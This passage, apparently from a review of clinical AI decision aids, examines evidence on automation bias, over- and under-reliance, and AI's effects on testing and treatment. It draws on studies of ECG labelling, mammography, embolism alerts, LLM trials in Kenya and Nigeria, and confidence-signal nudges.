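| Right | No | 89.0% | 87.4% | 1.6 |
| Right | Yes | 92.2% | 93.7% | −1.5 |
| Wrong | No | 84.0% | 14.3% | 69.7 |
| Wrong | Yes | 88.6% | 9.4% | 79.2 |
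| All | No | 87.7% | 67.9% | 19.8 |
| All | Yes | 91.2% | 71.2% | 20.0 |

Students were almost as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Part of the 70-to-79-point difference after wrong advice was unavoidable, because anyone who sensibly follows a usually correct aid will be too confident when it is wrong. The difference of about 20 points across all advice is better evidence of false confidence.

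Explanations did not change the overall difference between confidence and accuracy, because they raised both by similar amounts. They made confidence better justified when the advice was right but less justified when it was wrong. Misleading explanations most affected students whose first choice had been right. After wrong advice, these students put 36% on the right medicine if they had seen no explanation, but only 21% if they had seen one.

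Some students saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, and the others saw a single recommendation. Students who saw the probabilities were less confident, and they were less accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they were more accurate than the others, both with explanations (12% against 7%) and without them (18% against 10%). Khanna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing uncertainty made the harm from explanations worse, because explanations reduced accuracy after wrong advice by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points with a single recommendation.

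Every student received advice, so the experiment cannot show how much of their false confidence the AI caused. The students also could not order tests. In the threshold example, though, a doctor who was 89% sure of a disease would be far above the treatment threshold and would not order the test that might reveal the mistake.

Doctors can also give AI advice too little weight and treat patients unnecessarily as a result. In the first part of the Danish survey, each physician saw either a dipstick result or an AI prediction, both described as having 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The dipstick result changed physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI prediction changed them by 7.6 points less. About a third of the physicians who saw AI predictions largely ignored them, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

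With these figures, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. Physicians allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, even if they otherwise used its predictions. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics changed their minds 40% of the time after a negative dipstick, and about 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI prediction. A general warning to distrust AI could therefore have increased unnecessary prescribing here. The tool was hypothetical and new to the physicians, so they might have learned to trust its negative results with experience.

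### Why clinicians might act on a flag they doubt

A clinician may order a test after a flag because they overestimate what a positive result means. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a 2021 survey in which Morgan and colleagues asked 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states to estimate the chance of disease in written cases before and after a test result. The table gives the estimates of attending (fully trained) physicians, which were closer to the evidence than those of residents or nurse practitioners.

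| Disease and test result | Physicians' estimate | Estimate from published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, positive X-ray | 95% | 46% to 65% |
| Pneumonia, negative X-ray | 50% | 10% to 19% |
| Breast cancer, positive mammogram | 50% | 3% to 9% |
| Breast cancer, negative mammogram | 5% | under 0.05% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, positive stress test | 70% | 2% to 11% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, negative stress test | 5% | 0.43% to 2.5% |

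A doctor who made the breast cancer estimates and used a testing threshold of 3.9% would order another test for a woman with a normal mammogram, even though her actual chance of cancer would be less than 1/75 of that threshold.

David Larson of the American College of Radiology objected that the survey did not ask about decisions. AuntMinnie quotes him as saying that clinicians might overestimate the chance of disease but allow for this when they decide what to do. In the threshold model, a doctor whose estimates are all ten times too high will still make the right decisions if their thresholds are also ten times too high. Few doctors order more tests after every normal mammogram, so many must make some such allowance. But an allowance learned from mammograms may not suit a new aid that gives a probability. A doctor who is used to acting at "50%" might wait too long if the aid gives a correct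 estimate of 9%.

Clinicians do not misjudge every test. The Danish physicians believed the dipstick had a sensitivity of about 76% and a specificity of about 50%, close to the survey's figures, and they used its results almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training helped, because it teaches doctors that a negative result for white blood cells rules out infection, but the physicians had not been taught an equivalent rule for the AI.

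A flag can also change a decision without changing what the doctor believes. The economists McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people may treat a recommendation as the default and be reluctant to depart from it. A doctor who overrules a flag might have to justify this in the patient's notes, or might fear regret if the aid turns out to be right.

The threshold model can include this cost. Let *K* be the cost to the doctor of not testing a flagged patient, in the same units as before. The testing threshold becomes

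((1 − specificity) × *C* + *T* − *K*) ÷ ((1 − specificity) × *C* + sensitivity × *B*)

In the example, a *K* of 2 units lowers the threshold from 3.9% to 1.7%. A doctor who ignores the flag and still puts the chance of disease at 2% would now order the test. Questions about confidence would not detect this kind of over-testing, because the doctor's estimate is correct.

Fear of blame may be one reason clinicians follow AI advice they doubt. Two of the radiologists in Kim's aneurysm experiment said they would feel legally obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked members of the public to judge physicians' decisions as mock jurors. The jurors judged physicians more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not protect physicians in the same way.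 These results suggest that physicians have a legal reason to follow AI advice when it agrees with usual practice, but not necessarily when it proposes an unusual test.

Legal worries probably vary by country. In the Danish survey, physicians who had seen the AI predictions wrote down what they considered when deciding whether to use them, and none mentioned liability. Huang and colleagues note that malpractice lawsuits are practically absent in Denmark compared with the United States.

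### Experiments that count treatments or tests

Very few experiments count the tests that clinicians order with and without AI advice. Mammography studies such as Taib's record which women the readers would recall for further tests. Kim and colleagues counted the MRI scans that residents recommended, and found more than twice as many when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The residents had also become less certain that the original scans were normal, so the extra tests came from doubt rather than false confidence.

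Experiments with language models usually grade written answers. In 2025 Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 92 physicians made decisions about patient care with or without GPT-4. They marked the answers with an expert scoring guide and did not include the number of tests as an outcome. A better score could reflect more useful tests, fewer useless ones, or better decisions about something other than testing.

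In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) gave 120 medical students in Wuhan 20 written cases, each with five possible medicines, only one of which was right. Students could prescribe one medicine or two, and the researchers counted any answer with two as overuse. The students answered, saw a recommendation and explanation from GPT-4, and answered again. GPT-4 was right on about 74% of the questions.

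The researchers divided the students equally among three payment schemes. One paid a fixed 3 yuan per case. Another paid 2 yuan for prescribing one medicine and 4 yuan for two, whether or not the medicines were right. The third paid the most for prescribing only the right medicine and less if any medicine was unnecessary or wrong. In every scheme, the researchers also donated to a children's cancer charity, and the donation depended on how well the student's choices would have served the patient.

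| Payment scheme | Prescribed two medicines: before AI | After AI | Included the right medicine: before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 24.3% | 16.0% | 56.3% | 77.3% |
| More for two medicines | 58.1% | 42.9% | 67.3% | 82.5% |
| Less for unnecessary or wrong medicines | 26.0% | 9.8% | 66.1% | 77.5% |

With advice, overuse fell under all three payment schemes, and students included the right medicine more often. Payment still affected what they prescribed. After seeing the advice, students who earned more for prescribing two medicines still prescribed two in 43% of cases, far more often than students under the other schemes had before seeing any advice.

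Some of the reduction in overuse follows from the design, because GPT-4 always recommended exactly one medicine and a student who simply copied it could not overuse medicines. An aid that listed several options might have the opposite effect. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, and its results do not separate right advice from wrong.

Some of what Wang and colleagues counted as overuse was also good for the imagined patient. The charity received 8 yuan for the right medicine alone, 6 for the right one and a wrong one, 2 for one wrong medicine and nothing for two. If a student gave the most likely medicine a probability *p* of being right and the next most likely a probability *q*, one medicine would earn an average of 2 + 6*p* yuan and both would earn 6(*p* + *q*). Adding the second medicine was therefore worthwhile whenever *q* was more than one-third. For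 example, a student who gave each of two medicines a probability of one-half would earn the charity an average of 5 yuan by choosing one and 6 by choosing both. Good advice reduces the need for such hedging, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the reduction in overuse was hedging and how much was waste.

A later version of the experiment included 196 practising physicians from a Wuhan hospital. AI advice made them 11 to 26 percentage points less likely to add an unnecessary medicine, depending on the payment scheme, and 10 to 13 points more likely to choose the best treatment. The reduction was not limited to students, then. However, a second medicine is a poor substitute for a test because it covers another possible diagnosis without showing which one is right.

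Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, counted test orders and compared them with laboratory results. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a plan that included tests and prescriptions, then revised it after receiving comments from a large language model. The researchers had developed the model's instructions partly to avoid excessive laboratory testing. After the revision, a physician examined and treated the patient independently, so neither version of the plan affected care.

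The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those whose physician had not ordered any, to find out which tests would have detected disease. This reduces partial verification.

The health workers changed their test orders for 33% of patients after reading the model's comments. They ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more negative tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. Some of the additional negative tests may have been worthwhile given the symptoms, but the workers did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

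The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient on average, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Its recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about equally likely to bring the plan closer to the physician's or move it further away. The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought it closer. They have much less training than physicians, so physicians might choose better.

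The result also depended on who judged the plans. University physicians who read the records afterwards, without knowing which plans had been made with the model, preferred the revised ones, but the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has only the records cannot allow for symptoms that the health worker missed or did not write down.

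## Trials and records from clinics that use AI

Records from working clinics show which scans, biopsies and drugs patients received. They can also cover several years, long enough for clinicians' habits to change. They rarely show whether the aid's advice was right, because most patients' diagnoses are never checked against a reference standard. They also cannot show what would have happened to the same patients without the aid.

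A randomised trial deals with the second problem by comparing similar groups of patients with and without the aid. If one group has more biopsies, the aid is probably the reason. Comparing the years before and after a hospital buys an aid gives weaker evidence, since staff, patients and referral habits change too. Even in a trial, the total number of scans can stay the same while doctors' choices get worse, for example if the aid leads them to order ten useless scans and skip ten useful ones.

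### False atrial fibrillation on computer-read ECGs

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the label. Ninety patients had unnecessary further tests, and 39 received inappropriate drug treatment.

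Unnecessary tests were more than twice as common as unnecessary treatment. In 43 patients the final diagnosis was paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which comes and goes. That diagnosis is hard to disprove because a doctor would expect a normal ECG between episodes.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, did a similar study of a different program, using ECGs from the first half of 2016 at 31 Swedish primary care centres. The program had labelled 988 patients with atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter, and was wrong about 89 of them (9%). The doctor's own interpretation was on file for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those (47%) the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need, though Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in their records. Five went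 for an ultrasound scan of the heart, three for a portable ECG recording and one for an exercise ECG.

The program in Lindow's study was wrong less often than the one in Bogun's, but doctors corrected a smaller share of its errors. This could reflect complacency, but the doctors also differed. Bogun's worked in a hospital, while Lindow's were primary care doctors, who cannot all be expert ECG readers. In all nine cases where Lindow's doctors asked a cardiologist for help, the cardiologist corrected the label. Uncorrected wrong labels affected 8.5% of the labelled patients in Bogun's study and at least 3.6% in Lindow's, so the lower error rate seems to have outweighed the lower correction rate.

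Some of these errors were probably systematic. Extra heartbeats had made the rhythm irregular in about half of the wrongly labelled ECGs, and a patient who often has extra beats may get the same wrong label next time. Major interference, for example from a moving leg, affected about a tenth, and a second recording would be more likely to expose those errors.

Both studies started from ECGs that the computer had labelled as abnormal, so they did not cover atrial fibrillation that it had missed. They also did not count the patients it had helped. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Tsai that measured both benefit and harm. When the computer was right, hospital residents interpreted 68% of ECGs correctly with its reading and 53% without it. When it was wrong, they interpreted 48% correctly with its reading and 57% without it. At those rates, the residents would do better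 with the computer if it was right about more than 38% of ECGs.

### Early computer-aided mammography

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. Over the next four years, seven of the 43 facilities in a study covering three US states adopted such software. All seven chose the same product, which marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to check.

At those seven facilities, the share of women whom radiologists recalled for further assessment rose from 10.1% to 13.2% after adoption, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The rate of cancer detection barely changed (4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after). Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were only 156 cancers after adoption and the rise could have been due to chance. If it was real, there were about 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer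 detected. The 36 facilities that never adopted the software recalled 11.2% of women, which was more than the seven adopters recalled before adoption and less than they recalled after.

The software placed up to four marks on an average mammogram. Radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer, and must have dismissed almost all of the false ones. But with that many, acting on even a tiny share is enough to raise the recall rate. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, a review, also attributes the disappointing results of such products in practice to false marks, and reports one or two per case.

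Later data suggest a smaller effect. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms taken at 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At the centres that adopted the software, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That is five extra women recalled per 1,000, compared with 31 in the earlier data. Sensitivity did not change, so the extra recalls still brought no clear benefit.

The software kept spreading despite these findings. More than 92% of US facilities used it by 2016, according to Imaging Technology News' *‘Unabated’ adoption of technology could lead to over-treatment, excessive costs* (2022), which reports on an editorial by Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for it in 2018. Elmore and Lee estimate that by then it was adding more than $400 million a year in unnecessary costs.

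### The Swedish mammography trial

A large randomised trial of a newer aid had much better results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden assigned 105,934 women either to screening supported by Transpara 1.7.0 or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using the AI found 338 cancers and recalled 1,110 women, compared with 262 cancers and 1,027 recalls in the other group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The table compares these figures with those from the seven US facilities.

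| Per 1,000 screened | US, before software | US, with software | Sweden, without AI | Sweden, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 | 19 | 21 |
| Cancers found at screening | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The Swedish AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found than the group without AI. Almost the same number of women in each group were recalled but did not have cancer (772 with AI and 765 without).

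Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI.

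The aids differed in how many marks they showed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used Transpara, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. They set it to show marks only on examinations that scored 8 or more, about 30% of the total, because they were concerned that too many marks would distract radiologists or cause false alarms. The radiologists knew the score from the start but read the images once before turning on the marks.

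The Swedish clinic also used the AI to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A score of 10 therefore led to a second reading before any recall. Readers could also refer a doubtful case to a meeting of two radiologists. About a tenth of examinations score 10, or roughly 5,300 in the AI group, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in total, so they must have cleared at least about four-fifths of the women with the top score. They did so despite instructions to recall the 1% at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

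The starting points also differed. European guidance sets a ceiling of 5% on recalls, according to the review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. The Swedish radiologists were used to letting minor findings pass and were already recalling only about 2% of women. Most women in the AI group also had one reader instead of two. A second reader can add false alarms as well as find cancers, so using fewer second readers may have offset any false alarms that the AI caused.

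The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. This makes the interval cancer result reassuring about omission errors. In Taib's reader study, experienced radiologists found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had not marked. If low scores had affected readers as strongly in Sweden, where a single radiologist read most of the low-scoring examinations, interval cancers would probably have increased. However, the trial measured only the overall result, so cancers that the AI helped to find could have offset others that readers missed because of it. All 16 radiologists also worked at one unit, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

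It is less clear how much finding the additional cancers helped the women. Screening and interval cancers together came to about 7.9 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.7 without. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar in both groups, so apart from chance, the AI led radiologists to find about 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women that would not otherwise have been found during follow-up. Some would have appeared later, when treatment might have been harder, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and about half of the non-invasive ones were high-grade, which makes it more likely that finding them early was useful.

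### Five years of embolism alerts

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied how radiologists' use of an AI aid changed over several years. A large US academic health system introduced FDA-cleared software for detecting pulmonary embolism at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers obtained records of 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists. When the software detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list, shows an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place in the list and get a grey marker.

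The table shows how often radiologists and the AI agreed, per 1,000 scans.

| | Radiologist diagnosed embolism | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 89 | 17 |
| AI did not flag it | 16 | 878 |

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected 12% (about 13% in the paper's detailed results), and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found nothing, radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

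Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall could reflect either learning or automation bias. The records cannot separate the two because they do not show which flags were right. The table gives two invented histories of 100 flags a year that would produce the same rejection rates.

| Per 100 flags | Learning: year 1 | Learning: year 2 | Automation bias: year 1 | Automation bias: year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
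| Real embolism, flag accepted | 70 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| Real embolism, flag rejected | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No embolism, flag accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| No embolism, flag rejected | 12 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 |

For every 100 flags, 18 more patients got blood thinners for a diagnosed clot. Those patients had clots if the radiologists were learning, but not if the radiologists were developing automation bias. Both could also have been happening, in which case only some of the patients had clots.

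The researchers suggest that the rejection rate may also have fallen because hospitals encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI, to reduce missed diagnoses and legal risk. The records include 309 radiologists from before the AI was introduced and 187 from afterwards, so the rate could also have fallen partly because sceptical radiologists left.

Radiologists diagnosed embolism in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, with no visible shift over time. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so an 18-point fall in rejections of its flags should have raised the diagnosis rate by about 1.9 percentage points if nothing else changed. The stable rate is evidence against a large increase in either false or correct diagnoses, but a change in patients could have hidden one, since the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

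Experts could settle much of this by rereading a sample of flagged scans without knowing what the AI or the original radiologist had decided. In the invented history of automation bias, 18 of the 88 flags accepted in the second year are false, so a sample of 50 would contain about ten false flags, compared with none in the history of learning. The hospitals could also run the software on scans from before 2019 to find out how often it agrees with radiologists who had no flag to follow. They could measure the effect of the flags directly by hiding the flag on a random selection of scans until the radiologist had written a first report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effects on diagnosis and health using the staggered start dates and the fairly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

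Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, but the differences between shifts were not statistically significant. If fatigue encouraged automation bias, radiologists would presumably reject fewer flags at night.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the flags while others accepted nearly all. Women rejected 11.6% on average and men 18.0%, and experience made no clear difference. Some of the variation is probably due to chance, because the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year. A radiologist with a 12% chance of rejecting each flag would reject none in about four years out of ten.

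The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image. Agreement with the flags was highest (91%) among those who did so for about a quarter of alerts, and was 81% among both those who rarely looked and those who looked most. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked ignored the AI, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. A radiologist's rejection rate alone does not show how carefully they check the AI's flags.

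#### Follow-up scans

Few second scans were available that might show whether the radiologist or the AI had been right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism without a flag in only 48 of these patients and had rejected a flag in only 26.

In the 48 cases where the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism and the AI had disagreed, the second scan led to the same disagreement in 15. Neither found an embolism in 26, and both found one in seven. Among the 26 patients for whom the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, neither found an embolism on the second scan in 17, and both found one in eight.

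These figures do not mean that radiologists were wrong in 26 of the 48 cases or that the AI was right in eight of the 26. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found an embolism on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of second scans. Treatment may have cleared the clot between scans, and a patient who had no clot on the first scan could have developed one later. The patients with second scans were also a small and unusual group. Only about 5% of patients with rejected flags had one, and doctors presumably chose those who still seemed ill.

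After the AI was introduced, the share of scans followed by another within 30 days rose from 3.6% to 5.3%. Patients were more likely to have another scan if the radiologist and the AI had disagreed, so the AI may have contributed by creating disagreements that doctors wanted to resolve. But more of the later patients came from emergency departments, and the monthly volume of these scans had tripled between 2013 and 2020, mostly before the AI was in use. Mortality was roughly unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring, although a before-and-after comparison could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

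### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer for language models. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an assistant called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

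AI Consult used GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, so its advice should have been fairly consistent. It automatically checked the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Officers could accept its suggestions, change them or ignore them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly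 spread between clinics; one clinic supplied 23% of the assistant group but only 9% of the other group.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could not show whether there was a smaller benefit. Their estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

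The assistant did not noticeably increase the few kinds of testing that the trial measured. With the assistant, officers tested 74 of the 1,447 patients they had classified as at risk of diabetes (5.1%), compared with 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) without it. They also classified a slightly smaller share of patients as at risk when they had the assistant (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues think the assistant may have identified some patients who already had diabetes, which would make screening them unnecessary. The trial did not report a total for all laboratory tests and scans.

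Antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with the assistant (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. Officers prescribed antibiotics to similar shares of patients with fever in both groups, so they may have chosen cheaper drugs instead of treating fewer people. The result needs confirming because the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial and compared several categories of medicine without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

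Six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice in 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, in 40 as neutral and in 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At most 42 of those cases could have involved advice rated unsafe or inappropriate. At least 674 therefore involved advice rated safe or neutral, so under-reliance was probably much more common than over-reliance.

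The physicians reviewed only alerts, so their ratings provide limited evidence about automation bias. If a green light on a seriously ill patient's notes reassured an officer and caused an omission error, the sample would not have included that patient. The physicians also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with the assistant. But officers could copy its suggestions into the notes, so the improvement may partly reflect what the assistant wrote and does not show that patients received better care. OpenAI gave the clinics computing credits and technical advice for building the assistant but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

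### Flags that recommend a particular test

Extra testing is easier to judge when a flag recommends one specific test that can confirm or rule out the disease. Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a randomised trial of such a flag in 2021. Their AI examined ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps weakly. An echocardiogram, a harmless ultrasound scan of the heart, can check this within minutes.

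The trial covered 22,641 adults who had an ECG in routine care. Researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to see the AI's result or not. The AI flagged about 6% of patients. Among flagged patients, 49.6% had an echocardiogram if their team could see the flag, compared with 38.1% if it could not. Doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of the first group and 14.5% of the second.

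For every 100 flagged patients, the AI led to 11.5 more echocardiograms and five more diagnoses, or 2.3 extra scans per extra diagnosis. Teams that could not see the flag needed 2.6 scans per diagnosis in flagged patients, so the additional scans led to a diagnosis at least as often as the ones doctors were already ordering. In terms of the threshold model, most of these patients were probably already above the testing threshold. Across all patients, 19.2% had an echocardiogram with the AI and 18.2% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

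A false flag in this trial would usually have led to one unnecessary heart ultrasound (echocardiogram), which would have corrected the AI's mistake. A false label of atrial fibrillation is more dangerous because a doctor may prescribe blood thinners in response. However, about half of the flagged patients in Yao's trial had no echocardiogram, so the trial does not show how often the AI was right about them. It also did not establish whether earlier diagnosis helped patients live longer or feel better.

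### Total testing and queues

None of these studies counted every test that followed AI advice. In the 2026 commentary *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, Ranji writes that nobody knows whether AI-assisted diagnosis leads to more testing overall, though he finds it plausible. Ranji is a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, and regularly uses AI in his practice. He worries that more testing could harm patients whose doctors never used AI.

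Ranji bases this on a study of a blood test that looks for DNA from many kinds of cancer. Sean Mann and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared eight regions of the UK's National Health Service that took part in a large trial of the test with 13 that did not. The study covered everyone being investigated for suspected lung, head and neck or upper digestive cancer, including people who had not taken the blood test. In the first year, patients in the regions with the test were more likely to have a delayed diagnosis, even after the researchers adjusted for staffing and hospital beds. Ranji thinks this happened because people with a positive blood test needed CT scans, specialists and biopsies, and the regions had no more of these than before. The regions were not randomly chosen, so some other difference between them could have contributed.

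A small increase in demand can cause a long queue when a service is nearly full. Suppose a hospital can do 100 CT scans a week and doctors request 98. If AI advice raises requests by 5%, to about 103, the waiting list grows by roughly three patients a week. After a year about 150 people are waiting, and each new patient waits a week and a half. The delay also affects patients whose doctors did not use AI, most of whom would be in the comparison group of an ordinary trial. If AI delayed diagnosis for both groups equally, the trial would find no difference between them. Researchers would have to compare whole hospitals or regions, as Mann and colleagues did, and record every patient's tests and waiting times.

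## Trials of measures against over-reliance

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice but have tested few of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that most of those reviews recommend training, explanations or human oversight without assessing whether they work. Two popular measures, heat maps and citations, have had disappointing results. In Jabbour's 2023 experiment, heat maps did not reliably keep hospital clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Physicians accepted more of an AI's wrong answers, as well as more of its right ones, when citations seemed to support them.

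A measure that makes clinicians warier of all advice can easily cause more errors than it prevents. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after right advice and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice. If a warning had stopped a fifth of each kind of change, it would have prevented about three errors and 22 corrections.

General wariness is a poor defence against systematic errors, because a clinician who looks harder at the same wrong answer may still find nothing odd about it. To expose a repeated error, a measure has to add evidence from another source, such as the clinician's own earlier diagnosis or the aid's record on similar patients.

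### An accuracy reminder and a traffic light

In June 2026 Qazi and colleagues, who had previously planted errors in GPT-4o's advice, published *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, without restricting the options. Seventy-two physicians trained in using language models each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations the researchers had generated with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

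The control group saw only the recommendations. When the other group opened the panel, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a percentage and a coloured light for that particular recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, the researchers had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each give a confidence score for the recommendation and averaged the three scores. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

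Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score covers all six cases, so it does not separate the nudges' effects on responses to wrong and right advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points per case. Planted errors seem to have lowered physicians' scores by roughly twice that, 28 points per case, in the group's 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and participants. If the nudges also made physicians doubt some right advice, the gain on the three cases with errors must have been larger than 15 points per case.

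The trial tested both nudges together, but other evidence suggests that the light produced most of the effect. In a study with 272 participants, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions. An overall figure is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone decide which answer to doubt.

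A physician needs almost no time to read a coloured light. Each recommendation requires three more model queries, which cost the hospital little compared with a physician's time.

### When the confidence signal is wrong

The planted errors probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers had altered the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made, and the other two models had no particular reason to share them. If GPT-5.1 made a mistake unprompted, it would tend to rate its own answer highly, and the other models might make the same mistake, as models often do.

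The colour rule makes this worse. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and GPT-5.1 gives a wrong answer with 100% confidence. The light turns red only if the other two models' average confidence is below 85%. If their confidence is 90% and 95%, the light is orange, as it is for most right answers with less than perfect confidence.

A physician who learned to trust such a light by seeing it catch planted errors could be far too sure of the recommendations it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 10% of the right ones. If it also turns red for 90% of the wrong ones, only 1.2% of the recommendations without a red light are wrong (10 of 820). If the models share most of the errors and the light catches only 30% of them, 8% of the recommendations without a red light are wrong (70 of 880).

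In Han's ultrasound study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's stated confidence was far from its actual accuracy, so the models' stated confidence gives little reason to expect the better result.

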